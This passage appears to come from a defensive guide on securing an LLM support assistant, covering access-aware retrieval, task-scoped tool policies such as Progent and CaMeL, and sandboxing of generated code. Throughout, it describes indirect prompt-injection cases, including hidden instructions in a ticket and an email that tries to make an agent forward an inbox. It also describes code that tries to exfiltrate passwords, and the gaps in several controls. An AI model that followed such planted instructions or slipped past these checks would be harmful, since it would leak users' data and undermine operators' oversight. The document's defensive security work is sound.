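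The company could instead keep separate indexes, such as one for personnel files and one for everything else. The search in Ana's session would then never touch the personnel index. Separate indexes suit a few highly sensitive groups of documents, but with many overlapping groups the company has to duplicate documents or search several indexes at once. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) describes a compromise that groups data by who may read it, then copies or merges groups within a storage limit.

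Some systems also follow links from one document to another, so a permitted document can lead to a forbidden one. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a defence called Retrieval Pivot that checks permission at every step.

### When the index has old permissions

An index usually stores a copy of each document's permissions with each of its chunks. If a long contract is split into 900 chunks, removing Ana's access means updating 900 entries. Suppose the index copies permissions from the document system at 2 a.m. every night, and Ben removes Ana's access at noon. She can no longer open the contract, but the assistant can still quote it to her for the next 14 hours.

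Storing groups instead of names solves part of the problem. If the contract is open to "support agents" and the application looks up Ana's groups for every search, she loses access as soon as she leaves the group. Storing groups doesn't help when the contract itself moves to another group, or when someone deletes it and its chunks stay in the index.

The application can catch these cases by checking with the document system that Ana may still open each source before adding the chunks to the prompt. For ten chunks, that takes at most ten lookups. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a similar second check. Filtering after the search is therefore a useful backup because it uses current permissions, though it is a poor sole defence. Neither check stops the hidden instructions in ticket 4812, because Ana is allowed to read the ticket.

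### Caches, summaries and shared memory

Restricted information can also reach Ana through cached answers. Suppose Ben asks which customers received refunds above $500, and the application caches the answer to save money. When Ana asks almost the same question, the cache returns Ben's answer without running the row policy or the document filter. Two support agents with the same role have different customers, so the application should keep a separate cache for each user rather than each role. It should also clear a user's cache when their permissions change. Both measures reduce the number of answers it can reuse.

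Summaries combine sources that may have different readers. If the nightly job summarises the week's tickets under its own wide role, the safe rule is that only people who may read every source may read the result:

readers(summary) = readers(d₁) ∩ readers(d₂) ∩ … ∩ readers(dₙ)

If Ana may read only 49 of the 50 tickets, she can't see the summary. This is often stricter than necessary, since a count of late deliveries reveals little about any one customer. The company can let a manager review such a summary and release it to more people, but the model that wrote it shouldn't make that decision.

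Many assistants also save notes to use in later conversations. If all users share one memory and Ben's session saves a note that a customer is under investigation for fraud, the note can appear in Ana's prompt. Each user should have a separate memory, and any shared notes need the same permission checks as documents. The application should also record where each note came from. Otherwise, Ana's own notes may preserve the contents of the contract after she has lost access to it.

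Shared memory can also spread an attack. If the assistant saves the hidden instructions from ticket 4812 as a note during Ana's session, they could enter Ben's prompt weeks later, and his session can issue refunds.

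## Permissions narrower than a role

A role sets only the upper limit on the permissions for any single request. Ana's role allows her to send email, but summarising ticket 4812 doesn't require it, so the assistant shouldn't be able to send email while it works on the summary.

Companies have accepted this gap because nobody could change an employee's permissions before every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents remove this obstacle because their tasks arrive as text, which software can use to work out the permissions when it assigns the work.

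A task-scoped permission lasts for one task and covers only the calls that the task needs. It can be narrower than a whole tool, because a policy can set conditions on a call's arguments as well as on the tool's name. If Ben asks for a refund of $80 on order 7731, the policy for that task might be:

```
allow search_tickets when ticket = 4812
allow issue_refund   when order = 7731 and amount <= 80
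```

The conditions matter because an attack can use a tool the task requires. *ToolFence* (2026) describes an agent whose task includes a payment. An attacker's message gets the agent to use a different account, and a check on the tool's name alone would let that payment through. In Ben's case, the equivalent would be a refund on the wrong order.

### How Progent writes and enforces a policy

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that checks every tool call against a policy of this kind. Each rule names one tool, either allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on the arguments, such as a maximum amount or a text pattern. In the version of May 2026, Progent handles a call as follows:

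1. It collects the rules for the tool in the call.
2. It tries the forbid rules first. If one matches, it blocks the call.
3. It then tries the allow rules. If one matches, the call runs.
4. If no rule matches, it blocks the call.

After blocking a call, Progent normally sends the agent an error message with the reason and a reminder of the user's task, so the agent can carry on with the rest of the task. A rule can also have Progent stop the agent or prompt the user for a decision.

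Ordinary code does all of this checking, but a language model writes the rules. It drafts the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before it has read any outside content. After each tool call, the model decides whether the policy might need an update without seeing the tool's result. If so, it reads the result and drafts a new policy. An attacker's text can influence that draft, so Progent checks the draft before using it.

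Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A change from P to P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and an expansion otherwise. Progent tests this with an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. In effect, the solver looks for a call that P′ allows and P blocks. If there is none, Progent applies the new policy automatically. If there is one, the change needs approval, even if it also removes five other tools. The approver can be a person, a rule for particular tools, or a setting that accepts or rejects every expansion.

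Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to follow the instructions in an email titled "TODOs for the week". The email turns out to contain a request to summarize the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account.

| Policy | What the agent has learned | What the policy allows | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Only the user's request | Searching for that one email | First draft |
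| P2 | The email asks for a summary on Slack | Also reading recent emails, looking up Slack details and sending Slack messages | Expansion, needs approval |
| P3 | The user's Slack name is `alice` | The same, but Slack messages only to `alice` | Narrowing, automatic |
| P4 | A recent email says to forward the inbox to an outside address | The same as P3 | None |

The last row shows the attack. If the model detects the injection, it proposes no change. If it follows the injection, it proposes adding `send_email`, which the solver classes as an expansion, and the approver can refuse. After a refusal, the agent still tries to forward the inbox, but Progent blocks the call because no rule in P4 allows `send_email`. The agent gets an error message and posts the summary to Slack as the user wanted.

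Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement. Between one approval and the next, the set of permitted calls can only stay the same or shrink:

A(P⁽⁰⁾) ⊇ A(P⁽¹⁾) ⊇ A(P⁽²⁾) ⊇ …

This guarantee limits the size of the set but doesn't ensure that the right calls are in it. P2 lets the agent message anyone on Slack. If a tool's result had given the attacker's Slack name as the user's, the change to P3 would have limited messages to the attacker, and Progent would have applied it automatically because it still narrowed the permissions. The guarantee also depends on whoever approves expansions. P2 was a reasonable expansion only because the user had asked the agent to follow that email.

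An organisation can add fixed rules that apply to every task. Progent checks these first, and the drafted policy can't override them. But if the fixed rules don't mention a call, the drafted policy decides. Leaving refunds off the list of allowed tools therefore isn't enough to block them, because the drafted policy could still allow them. A company that wants Ana's role to limit what the drafted policy can allow has to write a rule forbidding `issue_refund` in her sessions, or keep the role check as a separate step.

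### What AgentDojo and ASB measure

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks for indirect prompt injection. AgentDojo simulates banking, Slack, travel booking and an office workspace. It plants malicious instructions in the data that tools return, and measures how many of the user's tasks the agent completes and how many attacks succeed. Agent Security Bench (ASB) has ten kinds of agent and five attack templates.

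Without a defence, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time on AgentDojo and 70.3% on ASB. Progent cut these rates to 1.0% and 3.9%, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. GPT-4o acted as both the agent and the policy writer. In these tests, Progent accepted every expansion automatically, as a careless user might. On AgentDojo, the initial policy alone cut attack success to 2.5%. When a careful person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

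Only 6% of the policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so a user who reviewed every expansion would see few requests. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed. Hand-written rules stopped those attacks too.

Progent also helped a model that was already fairly resistant. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, attack success fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

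Progent's security results look solid. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against injections that a model kept rewriting according to which attempts succeeded. On three of AgentDojo's settings, Progent reduced the attacks' success rate from 8.7% to 1.5% against GPT-5.4-mini and from 34.7% to 3.6% against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The results on completed tasks are less reassuring, because both benchmarks favour defences that plan ahead. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ASB task takes one step and offers three tools. AgentDojo tasks take about three and a half steps, and only 6 of the 97 require the agent to change its plan after reading something. A defence can therefore do well by choosing all its tool calls at the start and refusing any others, which wouldn't work for an assistant that has to read a ticket to find out what to do.

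Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 60 tasks in which the agent always has to replan. The tasks take about seven steps on average, with 33 tools available, and each includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that says to log in first. Progent completed far fewer of these tasks, even when nobody was attacking:

| Benchmark and model | Completed with no defence | Completed with Progent |
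|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 73.7% |
| AgentDojo, DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 78.9% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 53.3% | 6.7% |
| AgentDyn, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 25.0% |
| AgentDyn, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 13.3% |

The AgentDojo rows come from Ma and colleagues, and the others from Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues found that the policy writer had trouble choosing permissions from a long list of tools, and its mistakes accumulated until Progent was blocking almost every useful tool late in a task. They probably tested a version earlier than May 2026, and stronger models may write better policies. But when Ma and colleagues also ran the AgentDyn tasks with GPT-4o-mini, completion fell from 46.7% to 6.7%, so the problem isn't limited to one test. The support assistant has only five tools, which should make its policies much easier to write.

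### Permissions on data, and rules about context

How well a rule about arguments works depends on how well its author knows the tool. One calendar tool may select events by start and end date, while another uses a time interval, so each needs its own rule. AC4A, Sharma and Grossman's framework for attaching permissions to resources, avoids this by having the application describe its data as a tree. A calendar's levels could be year, month and day. A permission for one branch covers everything below it.

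Suppose a user has granted an agent permission to read January 2026, and the agent asks for all events from 1 January to 15 February. AC4A runs a coverage check:

1. Code from the calendar application translates the call into the permissions it needs, here reading January and reading February.
2. AC4A goes through the permissions that the user has granted and subtracts what each one covers. Subtracting January leaves February.
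3. Since something is left, AC4A blocks the call and shows the user the remainder, which tells them what they would have to grant.

The application's developer decides how precise the first step is. The code could list the 46 days the agent asked for, or it could round up to two whole months. If it rounds up, and the user has granted January and the first 15 days of February, AC4A refuses a call that the user meant to allow. Rounding down to January is worse, because an agent with permission only for January could then read two weeks of February that the user never granted.

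Users normally grant permissions through a dashboard. They can also describe what they want to allow, such as letting the agent see July's events, and check the permission a model writes from that description. When AC4A blocks a call, the agent can ask the user, look for a way around the block, or suggest the missing permission for approval. In a fourth mode, called YOLO, a model grants whatever permission the call needed and the agent tries again. Sharma and Grossman say this mode provides no security beyond a log. They demonstrate AC4A through two case studies, a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking, so there is no attack success rate to compare with Progent's.

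*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, takes the circumstances of a call into account by applying attribute-based access control to agents. A rule can refer to the agent's identity, role and trust level, the tool and its arguments, the destination address, and earlier events in the session. A small client in the application reports each call to a central server, which allows it, denies it or sends it to a person for review. Connecting an existing agent takes about ten lines of code.

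The session history is the most useful of these attributes. A rule could stop the support assistant from emailing anyone outside the company once the session has read order records. Progent's rules and AC4A's permissions can't express this directly, because they apply to one call at a time. In Progent, the model would have to remove `send_email` from the policy after the read. Luo and colleagues report no measurements of AgentGuard, so it's unclear how many attacks it stops or how much ordinary work it blocks.

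### When permitted steps add up to a leak

The main objection to all these policies is that steps that are each permitted can together cause harm. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to answer ticket 4812 instead of summarising it. The assistant now needs permission to read tickets, read order records and send email. The hidden instructions tell it to read order records and email them out, which takes only permissions that the task requires. Surapani and colleagues give a more general version of this example, in which an agent reads a sensitive file and then sends an email.

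Conditions on arguments solve much of this. The policy can let the assistant read only one customer's records and send email only to that customer's address, so nobody else's data can leave. But that customer is the stranger who wrote the ticket, so the email goes to the stranger. If the customer's record includes a note that staff suspect fraud, the assistant can email the note to the customer without violating the policy.

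*AgentRaft* (2026) calls the general problem data over-exposure. A tool returns a whole file when the task needs one line, and the agent then passes on more than that line. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) tests whether models put private details from their context into tool arguments where they don't belong. Under the weakest privacy instructions, agents disclosed protected information 66.7% of the time. The strongest instructions reduced this to 26.7%, with large differences between models. Two versions of DeepSeek disclosed nothing, while three versions of Claude disclosed protected information in 8 of 18 sessions. The sample is small, but it is enough to show that telling a model to protect private information isn't a dependable control.

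### Tracking where data came from

One approach is to track data from the tool that returned it to the call that uses it. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) splits the agent in two. The trusted agent has the user's permissions but never sees text from outside. An untrusted agent reads that text and has few permissions, or none by default.

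If Ana asked this system to answer ticket 4812, the trusted agent would fetch the ticket and receive a placeholder such as `#DATA0` instead of the text. It would send the placeholder to the untrusted agent and ask what the customer wants. The untrusted agent would read the ticket, including the hidden instructions, and write an answer. The trusted agent would receive another placeholder, `#DATA1`, and could put it in an email without reading the answer. The hidden instructions would therefore never reach the agent that can send email.

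They could still affect what the email says. The system therefore alerts the user whenever a placeholder goes into a call that the untrusted agent could not make itself. It also alerts the user when the trusted agent tries to read outside text as instructions, as it must when the user asks it to follow an installation guide from the web. The alert shows the text, its source and where it is going. Developers and users can mark some sources as trusted to reduce the number of alerts.

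Kim and colleagues tested this on modified versions of AgentDojo and AgentBench OS, a set of tasks that use shell commands. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, attacks affected 81% of the undefended agent's tasks and none of the protected agent's. But the researchers counted an attack as stopped if the system raised an alert, whether or not a real user would have clicked "approve". The system raised about 1.5 alerts per task, compared with 4.1 for one that asks the user about every call.

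The protection also cost some completed work:

| GPT-4o | No defence | Prompt Flow Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed | 81.4% | 61.9% |
| AgentBench OS tasks completed | 89.5% | 68.4% |
| Average time per AgentDojo task | 5.5 seconds | 8.9 seconds |

Most of the lost tasks failed because the models mishandled the placeholders, for example by referring to one that didn't exist. All the models dated from 2024, so current ones would probably lose fewer tasks. The alerts are harder to eliminate. At a support desk, nearly every reply depends on what a customer wrote, so nearly every reply would trigger an alert.

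Prompt Flow Integrity mainly keeps untrusted text away from powerful tools. Protecting the note about fraud instead requires tracking secret data to the people who might receive it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes FlowSeal, which lists the protected records an agent has read and checks the destination before the agent sends or shares anything. FlowSeal allows messages to trusted destinations and blocks those to untrusted ones. If a destination is in neither group, a separate model compares the message with the protected records, and FlowSeal can have the agent rewrite the message without them. This should block less legitimate work than a ban on sending, but the decision again depends partly on a model's judgement.

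### CaMeL and the price of planning first

CaMeL applies the same idea more strictly. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a privileged model writes a plan from the user's request alone, and a quarantined model with no tools processes the untrusted data. An interpreter then runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a policy before every tool call. For Ana's request, the plan might look like this:

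```
ticket = search_tickets(4812)
order  = query_db(customer = ticket.customer)
reply  = quarantined_model("Write an answer", ticket, order)
send_email(to = ticket.customer_email, body = reply)
```

The privileged model writes these four lines before anything has read the ticket. The hidden instructions can change the wording of the reply, but they can't add a fifth line or choose another recipient.

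The interpreter also records that the reply came from both the ticket and the customer's record. A policy can then require the recipient to have permission to read every source, which is also the safe rule for summaries. If the record contains a staff-only note, the interpreter blocks the email even if the reply never mentions the note, because it tracks only which data was used to produce the reply. The company could avoid most of these unnecessary blocks by leaving the note out of what `query_db` returns for this task.

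Another drawback of planning first is that the model needs to know the format of a tool's output, because it has to write a plan that uses the output before seeing any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that the tool descriptions in AgentDojo lacked this information and that CaMeL needed it to be reasonably useful. The paper describes adding the formats as a modest, one-time job for each set of tools.

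Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task completion. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes its performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an undefended agent. In tests by Ma and colleagues, CaMeL cut completion with GPT-5.4-mini from 77.2% to 52.6%, and it reduced completion more than any other defence on four of the five models. Differences in models and tool descriptions may explain part of the disagreement. CaMeL did provide strong protection in Ma and colleagues' tests, where adaptive attacks succeeded no more than 1.8% of the time on any model.

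On AgentDyn, CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four models that Li and colleagues report in detail. This is expected, because every task requires actions that the agent can discover only by reading outside content, and CaMeL is designed to stop agents from discovering actions that way. Its attack success rate was also zero, but that is easy to achieve when the agent completes no tasks. CaMeL is much better suited to requests whose steps are known, such as "answer this ticket", than to requests like "do what this ticket asks".

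### Limits on totals

Repeating a permitted call can also cause harm. If the company allows refunds of up to $500, twenty refunds of $499 would each pass the check but together cost $9,980. A daily limit of $1,000 on the assistant's total refunds would block the third one.

The payment service should count refunds across all sessions. Otherwise, an attacker could evade the limit by spreading refunds over twenty tickets. On a busy day, the limit will force some customers to wait for a person to approve their refunds. An attacker could also use up the limit to delay other customers' refunds.

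Surapani and colleagues name such limits, which they call aggregation bounds, as one of the two main unsolved problems in authorizing agents. Money and records are easy to count, but information isn't. They give the example of a personal assistant that combines a calendar, location data, emails and contacts, and infers a relationship that doesn't appear in any of them. A limit of 50 records per day doesn't prevent this if five records are enough for the inference. They mention as possible directions query budgets, approval for sensitive conclusions, and limits on what the data may be used for.

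### Actions that can be undone

Another approach is to let the agent act and make its mistakes reversible. GoEX, a research system that Patil and colleagues proposed in 2024, lets a user undo what the agent did. If an action can't be undone, GoEX limits in advance how much damage the action can do. The design is based on the observation that people often find it easier to judge an action after seeing its result than beforehand.

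The support company could hold each refund for 30 minutes before paying it, queue outgoing email for ten minutes, and mark records as deleted a month before erasing them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise recommends that sensitive tools support trial runs, previews, confirmation and rollback.

Making actions reversible blocks almost no legitimate work, which makes it attractive for tasks where a strict policy would get in the way. However, customers wait longer for their money, and developers have to build a way to undo each action. The delay is also useless unless someone checks the actions during it. Nothing can undo a leak once a stranger has read an email, so the company still has to control what the assistant sends.

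### Who writes the policy

A model drafts the policy in Progent, the user grants permissions in AC4A, and an administrator writes the rules in AgentGuard. Prompt Flow Integrity relies on developers to label their tools and data. Each of these approaches can fail. Users get tired of granting permissions one at a time, administrators can't foresee every task, and a model can leave out a tool the task turns out to need.

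Hand-written rules work very well when the environment is known. *LivePI* (2026) tested an agent that could use crypto wallets, firewall settings, private data and email. Adding seven custom rules to a standard set cut the attack success rate to 0%, with little effect on a separate suite of 123 ordinary tasks. But the same researchers chose the rules and ran the attacks, so the rules probably worked better in these tests than they would against a new attacker.

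Permissions drafted by a model are safer if each part of the draft has a fixed source. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) presents IntentCap, in which a model writes short-lived permissions from the user's request, workflow instructions, tool definitions and the system's state. Each source controls only certain fields, and ordinary code checks the draft before any action takes effect. For instance, the recipient of an email might have to come from the user's request rather than a tool's description.

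An attack's success can also depend on how much the user's request leaves open. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo tasks on this basis. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, a standard attack succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the user had specified the action and all its details. It succeeded in 87.5% when the user had left the choice of action to outside content, although there were only 24 such cases.

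The support company can therefore have its security team write the roles and the firm prohibitions, while its developers write a policy for each common task, such as summarising a ticket, answering one or paying a refund, and attach it to a button. A model drafts policies only for requests that fit none of these tasks, and a person approves any expansion of permissions. This approval helps only if the person reads what they are approving.

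This also offers a way to handle "triage these tickets", a request whose permissions nobody can list in advance. The assistant gets permission only to read and sort the tickets, then returns a list of suggested actions. Ben starts each action he agrees with as a new task, with its own policy and in a session where the model hasn't read the other tickets. He has to click more often, but a stranger's ticket can at most lead the assistant to suggest a refund.

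## What a sandbox confines and how

An enforcement point can check the order and amount in a refund before the call runs. But the argument of `run_python` is a whole program, and nobody can reliably predict what a program will do by reading it, so the limits have to apply while it runs. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that an application can inspect a tool call beforehand, but once the call starts another program, the application can neither see nor control what that program does.

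A sandbox sets these limits by restricting what the code inside it can reach. When Ana asks for a chart of this month's tickets, the company could restrict the program like this:

| What the sandbox restricts | Limit for Ana's chart |
|---|---|
| Files | Read a copy of this month's tickets and write to one temporary folder |
| Network | No connections |
| Processes and system calls | Run Python, but not see or stop other programs or change the machine's setup |
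| Secrets | No passwords or tokens in files, settings or memory |
| Computing resources | One processor core, 512 MB of memory and 30 seconds |

The last limit mostly protects other users. Without it, a program stuck in a loop could slow the assistant down for all 300 of them.

### Why generated code needs one

Early frameworks for building LLM-integrated applications often ran code written by the model directly on the server. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMSmith, a tool that finds where this is dangerous by searching a framework's source code for paths from the functions developers call to functions that execute code. In 11 frameworks it found 20 vulnerabilities, 19 of which could let an outsider run code on the server. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of the 20. The researchers then tested 51 applications that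 might be affected and successfully attacked 17 of them.

Those counts are out of date and are weak evidence about current frameworks. The cause remains, because a model still writes the code and untrusted text can still influence what it writes.

Liu and colleagues doubted that ordinary server sandboxes would suit these frameworks, because they thought the sandboxes were too large for lightweight applications and that strict limits might break features. Strict limits still break features, but the objection about size is much weaker now that some sandboxes start in a few milliseconds.

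### Sandboxes that share the host's kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system. A program can't open a file or a network connection by itself, so it makes a system call, which is a request for the kernel to do it. A sandbox can either restrict the system calls a program may make to the host machine's kernel or give the program a different kernel to call.

A process sandbox takes the first approach and runs the code as an ordinary process with extra restrictions. Linux and macOS provide several mechanisms for this:

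- Linux namespaces give a process its own view of part of the system. It might see only a few folders, or a network with no connections. A small program called bubblewrap sets namespaces up without administrator rights.
- seccomp filters block system calls that the program has no reason to make.
- Landlock limits which file paths a process may read or write and which network ports it may use.
- Seatbelt, on macOS, has the kernel enforce a policy on files, network connections and other resources.

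*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines Landlock and seccomp. The kernel enforces fixed rules, such as which folders are readable. A supervisor process outside the sandbox handles decisions that depend on what the program does, such as which address it tries to contact. The supervisor also limits memory and the number of processes, although Wang and Zheng consider the kernel's own resource limits stronger against code that tries to exhaust memory.

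A container packages a program with the libraries it needs. It also uses namespaces and seccomp, along with cgroups, the kernel feature that caps memory and processor time. A container looks like a separate machine from the inside, but it uses the host's kernel. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) checked which kernel version was visible inside five sandbox products, and the container-based one showed the host's version. If the host's kernel has a flaw that an ordinary program can trigger, code in any container on the machine may be able to trigger it.

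### Sandboxes with a different kernel

gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the code and the host. According to *Caging the Agents* (2026), this program intercepts all of the code's system calls and controls its access to the host. It has to make some system calls of its own, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that its filter allowed only 84 kinds, out of more than 300 in Linux.

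A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. A hypervisor divides the real hardware among the virtual machines. A full virtual machine usually boots a complete operating system with many simulated devices. MicroVMs, such as those Amazon's Firecracker creates, leave out most of these devices, so they start faster and give an attacker fewer devices to exploit. *SideKernel* (2026) explains that code in a microVM can't reach the host's kernel directly unless it first breaks out of the program that runs the virtual machine. Firecracker's version of that program is allowed to make 55 kinds of system call.

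Virtual machines still share the hardware and the hypervisor. Firecracker depends on KVM, a hypervisor built into the Linux kernel, so *Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) counts the whole host kernel among the things Firecracker users have to trust.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov also recorded the host system calls each product made while running the same data-analysis program. The Firecracker product made 13 different calls, gVisor 41 and the container 62. The type of sandbox doesn't fully determine how well it confines a program, however. Another microVM product, microsandbox, had no system call filter on its host process.

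WebAssembly is a compact instruction format first made for web browsers. The program that runs it, called a runtime, confines the code to its own block of memory, a form of software-fault isolation. The code can reach files or the network only through functions that the runtime provides. Segarra, Penna and colleagues (2026), in *Nanvix*, point out that WebAssembly lets applications share a single process, whereas containers share a kernel and the virtual machines of different customers share only a hypervisor. A flaw in a WebAssembly runtime could therefore expose everything else in its process. WebAssembly is also awkward for `run_python`, because the company needs Python and many packages compiled for it.

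### What isolation costs

| Technology | Start-up time | Cost while running | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox (Sandlock) | 6 ms | No measurable loss of speed in the Redis database | Wang and Zheng |
| Container (Docker) | About 0.26 s | Redis handles about 24% fewer requests | Wang and Zheng |
| Container (Docker) | 0.38 s or 0.57 s | – | Moore and Zenla |
| gVisor | 0.68 s | – | Moore and Zenla |
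| gVisor | – | 20% to 40% overhead on sequential file reads, and 2 to 5 ms more per new connection | *Caging the Agents* |
| Kata Containers, which run each container in a light virtual machine | 1.9 s | – | Moore and Zenla |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | 2.4 s | – | Moore and Zenla |

Moore and Zenla's paper gives two different startup times for Docker, and both researchers work for Edera, which sells a competing virtual machine system. Their Firecracker figure also looks high. Segarra and colleagues report that some commercial services can start new applications in less than 100 ms. They say their own stripped-down virtual machines start in a few milliseconds, ten times faster than restoring a microVM from a snapshot, a saved copy of its memory. These figures depend heavily on whether they include the time to boot an operating system.

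WebAssembly starts faster than containers. In *Kirin* (2026), WebAssembly's slowest starts were about five times faster than Docker's. *WebAssembly and Unikernels* (2025) found that Firecracker's start-up time varied less with function complexity than WebAssembly's did.

For a program like Ana's, loading software packages can take longer than starting the sandbox. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container with three common Python packages on a machine that had no copy of the container's files. This took 17.4 seconds, including 15.0 to download and unpack the packages. With everything already on disk, importing one of the packages took 2.7 to 7.3 seconds. Restoring a snapshot made after the import took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

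Larger snapshots take longer to restore. For a snapshot of m megabytes, Sivaraman and colleagues measured approximately

restore time = 0.32 + 0.0031 × m seconds

A 100 MB snapshot therefore takes about 0.6 seconds, and a 500 MB one takes about 1.9 seconds. The system keeps several small snapshots and picks whichever will start each program soonest.

Snapshots can leak data. If the company took one after Ana's program had run, Ben's sandbox could start with her tickets in its memory. Segarra and colleagues say that customers can safely share a snapshot only if it contains no customer's code and nothing that a customer's code has influenced. The restored system must also reseed its random number generator, or two copies could generate the same secret keys.

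The support company should use gVisor or a microVM because it runs code that strangers can influence on a server that holds many people's data. A process sandbox is a reasonable choice for a coding agent on a developer's laptop, where a task may run dozens of short commands a minute. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel attacks from Sandlock's scope and recommend a microVM for hostile code from many customers.

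NVIDIA recommends a separate kernel but treats limits on network access and file writes as mandatory. These priorities make sense because a microVM that contains the database password and has an open internet connection can leak the password without anyone breaking out of it.

### When `run_python` tries to send out a password

Take the earlier program that draws Ana's chart but also tries to send the database password to an outside address. Under the limits in the first table, it would fail at each step:

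1. It tries to open the application's settings file. The sandbox contains only Python, its packages and a copy of the tickets, so the file isn't there.
2. It looks in its environment variables, the named settings that a program normally inherits from whatever started it. Developers often put passwords there, but the sandbox started with these settings cleared.
3. It tries to contact the outside address. The sandbox has no network connection, so the attempt fails.

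Ana still gets her chart, because drawing it takes only the tickets. If the company had set only some of the limits, the result would have been different:

| | Network open | Network limited |
|---|---|---|
| Files open | The program reads the password and sends it out | The program reads the password but can't send it directly. It can print it, or alter a file that another program will run later |
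| Files limited | The program can't find the password, but it can send out the tickets | The program can't find the password or contact anyone. It can still print the tickets |

Anthropic makes a similar argument in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent. Without network limits, the agent could send out the keys a developer uses to log in to other machines, and without file limits, it could tamper with the system to gain network access.

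Printing matters because whatever the program prints goes back to the model, which might then call `send_email`. A leak needs two things:

leak possible = (the code can read the secret) AND (some route out is open)

Data can leave the sandbox through the program's output as well as the network, and the company can't block the output without losing the chart. The safest approach is to keep passwords out of the sandbox. But the program needs the tickets, so the policy for Ana's task should leave out `send_email`.

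### How a proxy enforces an egress allowlist

Some programs need internet access, often to install packages. Installing everything beforehand is hard because the packages an agent will need aren't known at the start. Sivaraman and colleagues examined 6,833 agent sessions, and in 30.8% of them the agent imported new packages after its first turn.

An egress allowlist can permit a few destinations, and a proxy, a program that relays network traffic, can enforce it from outside the sandbox. In Claude Code it works like this:

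1. The sandbox blocks every direct route to the network. On Linux, the code runs in a network namespace with no outside connection. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks connections other than the one to the proxy.
2. The code asks the proxy to connect to a host, such as a package registry.
3. The proxy compares the host's name with the allowlist, which starts empty. If the name isn't there, the proxy refuses the connection or waits for a decision, depending on the settings.
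4. If the name is on the list, the proxy looks up its address. It refuses names that lead only to local addresses, where private services may be listening.
5. Otherwise, it makes the connection and relays the data.

The proxy runs outside the sandbox, so code inside can't edit the list of allowed hosts. A program that ignores the proxy can't connect. This is safe but inconvenient, because most database drivers ignore the proxy and fail even when their host is on the list.

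An allowlist of host names is a coarse control, because if it includes `github.com`, code can upload data to an attacker's account there. By default, Claude Code's proxy also doesn't decrypt traffic and relies on the host name the program gives, so a program may be able to reach a different site from the one it named.

Sandlock can apply narrower rules, such as allowing downloads from one part of a site but no uploads. For encrypted connections, the code in the sandbox must accept a certificate that lets the proxy decrypt its traffic. Checking destinations this way adds about 35 microseconds to a short exchange of messages, which is negligible next to a call to a language model. NVIDIA also advises restricting which servers a program can use to look up host names, because the program can hide data in the names it looks up.

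Ana's chart doesn't need any of this. The company can install the usual charting packages beforehand and leave the network off.

### Credentials the code never sees

A coding agent that works with a private repository needs a credential, but the code could print or send out any secret inside the sandbox. The proxy can solve this by adding the credential after the request leaves the sandbox.

Claude Code gives sandboxed code a placeholder instead of the real token. The code puts the placeholder in its request, and the proxy replaces it with the token before forwarding the request to the server. This lets the code authenticate without ever having the token. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to make the swap. If decryption isn't set up, the server receives the placeholder and rejects the login, but the token is not exposed.

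The developer should also list which hosts may receive each token. Without such a list, Claude Code's proxy inserts the real token into requests to every host on the allowlist, some of which may not need it.

*Tracekit Box* (2026) also lets the agent use credentials that are kept outside the sandbox, and it runs the agent in a Firecracker microVM. NVIDIA suggests a service that issues short-lived tokens on demand.

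Hiding a credential from code doesn't limit what the code can do with it. A proxy that attached the company's shared payment credential to every request would be a confused deputy, just as the assistant is when it uses the shared account. The proxy should attach Ana's token instead.

### A remote call from inside the sandbox

A sandbox doesn't stop a harmful request to a service on its allowlist, as the refund in Ana's session showed. If the company let `run_python` contact the payment service so that Ana could chart past refunds, the program could request a new refund too.

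The sandbox also can't undo what happens on another company's computers. Sandlock, for example, can set aside a program's file changes for the developer to inspect, then keep or discard them when the program ends. It can't do this for network requests. Wang and Zheng suggest holding outgoing requests until the application accepts the program's work, but that wouldn't suit a program that needs a reply before it can continue.

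For Ana's chart, the company should give the program a copy of the refund records instead of access to the payment service.

### A project folder that trusted programs read

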